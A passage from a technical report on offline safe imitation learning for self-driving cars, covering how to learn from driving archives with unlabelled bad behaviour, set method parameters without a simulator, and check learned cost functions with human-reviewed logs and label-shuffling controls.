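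The manufacturer knows which car each log came from, and its crash logs could determine the direction. However, LEOS-IL then improves its policy by practising in the environment. It also assumes that all drivers share the same bad behaviour, but one may speed and another may follow too closely. Pandian and Baheri's density-ratio method handles corrupted archives without this practice, but it needs a small set of trajectories verified as clean.

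### Choosing settings without a simulator

Researchers with a simulator can choose a method's settings by running the resulting policy and measuring how unsafe its behaviour is, as Jang and colleagues did for DWBC. SafeDICE computes the share of bad behaviour in the unlabelled data itself, but researchers must still choose its classifier penalty and number of training steps. Burnwal and colleagues used 5-step clips for SafeMIL on speed-limit tasks and 10-step clips on navigation tasks, and gave OSIL a different safety weight for each group of tasks. It is unclear which of these settings would suit a car.

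The bad share is the easiest to settle, because people can measure it. If reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen archive logs and find 60 bad ones, the share of bad logs is 20%, give or take 4.5 points. At ten minutes a log, this takes 50 hours and also produces 240 logs that reviewers found acceptable, which can be used in methods that require good examples. The formulas use the share of bad steps, though, so reviewers should also mark where the bad driving occurs.

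The same sample can be used to set a cutoff on the learned cost. If a cutoff rejects 57 of the 60 bad logs, its true rejection rate for bad logs is probably between 86% and 98%. The share of reviewed good logs it rejects is an estimate of how much acceptable driving it discards.

Marked crash logs kept out of training provide another check. If the learned cost ranks every bad log above every good one, and marked and unmarked bad logs are alike, a held-out crash log will score higher than a random archive log with probability $1-\eta/2$. If $\eta$, the share of bad logs in the archive, is 20%, this probability is 90%. A result of 99% should cause concern, because the cost has probably learned something peculiar to the marked crashes, such as ice.

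Choosing when to stop training is harder. The SafeDICE and SafeMIL experiments used a fixed number of training steps, around a million, which requires no simulator but may not suit other data. One could instead stop when the policy no longer gets better at predicting actions in held-out good logs, but this check would not detect covariate shift.

Estimating a policy's total cost from the logs would be more direct. The standard correction weights each log by a product over all its steps, where each factor is the policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the driver's. With one decision per second for ten minutes and a ratio of 1.1 at each, the product is about $7\times10^{24}$, so a single log could determine the estimate. Using the learned cost's Q-function avoids the product, but any error in that cost carries over to the estimate.

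Li and colleagues recommend running offline methods with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. The manufacturer could run a similar control by moving the crash labels to random archive logs and retraining. If the new policy makes nearly the same choices as the original on held-out logs, the crash labels contributed almost nothing. If the choices differ, reviewers can watch the moments where the policies disagree and judge which is safer before either one controls a car.
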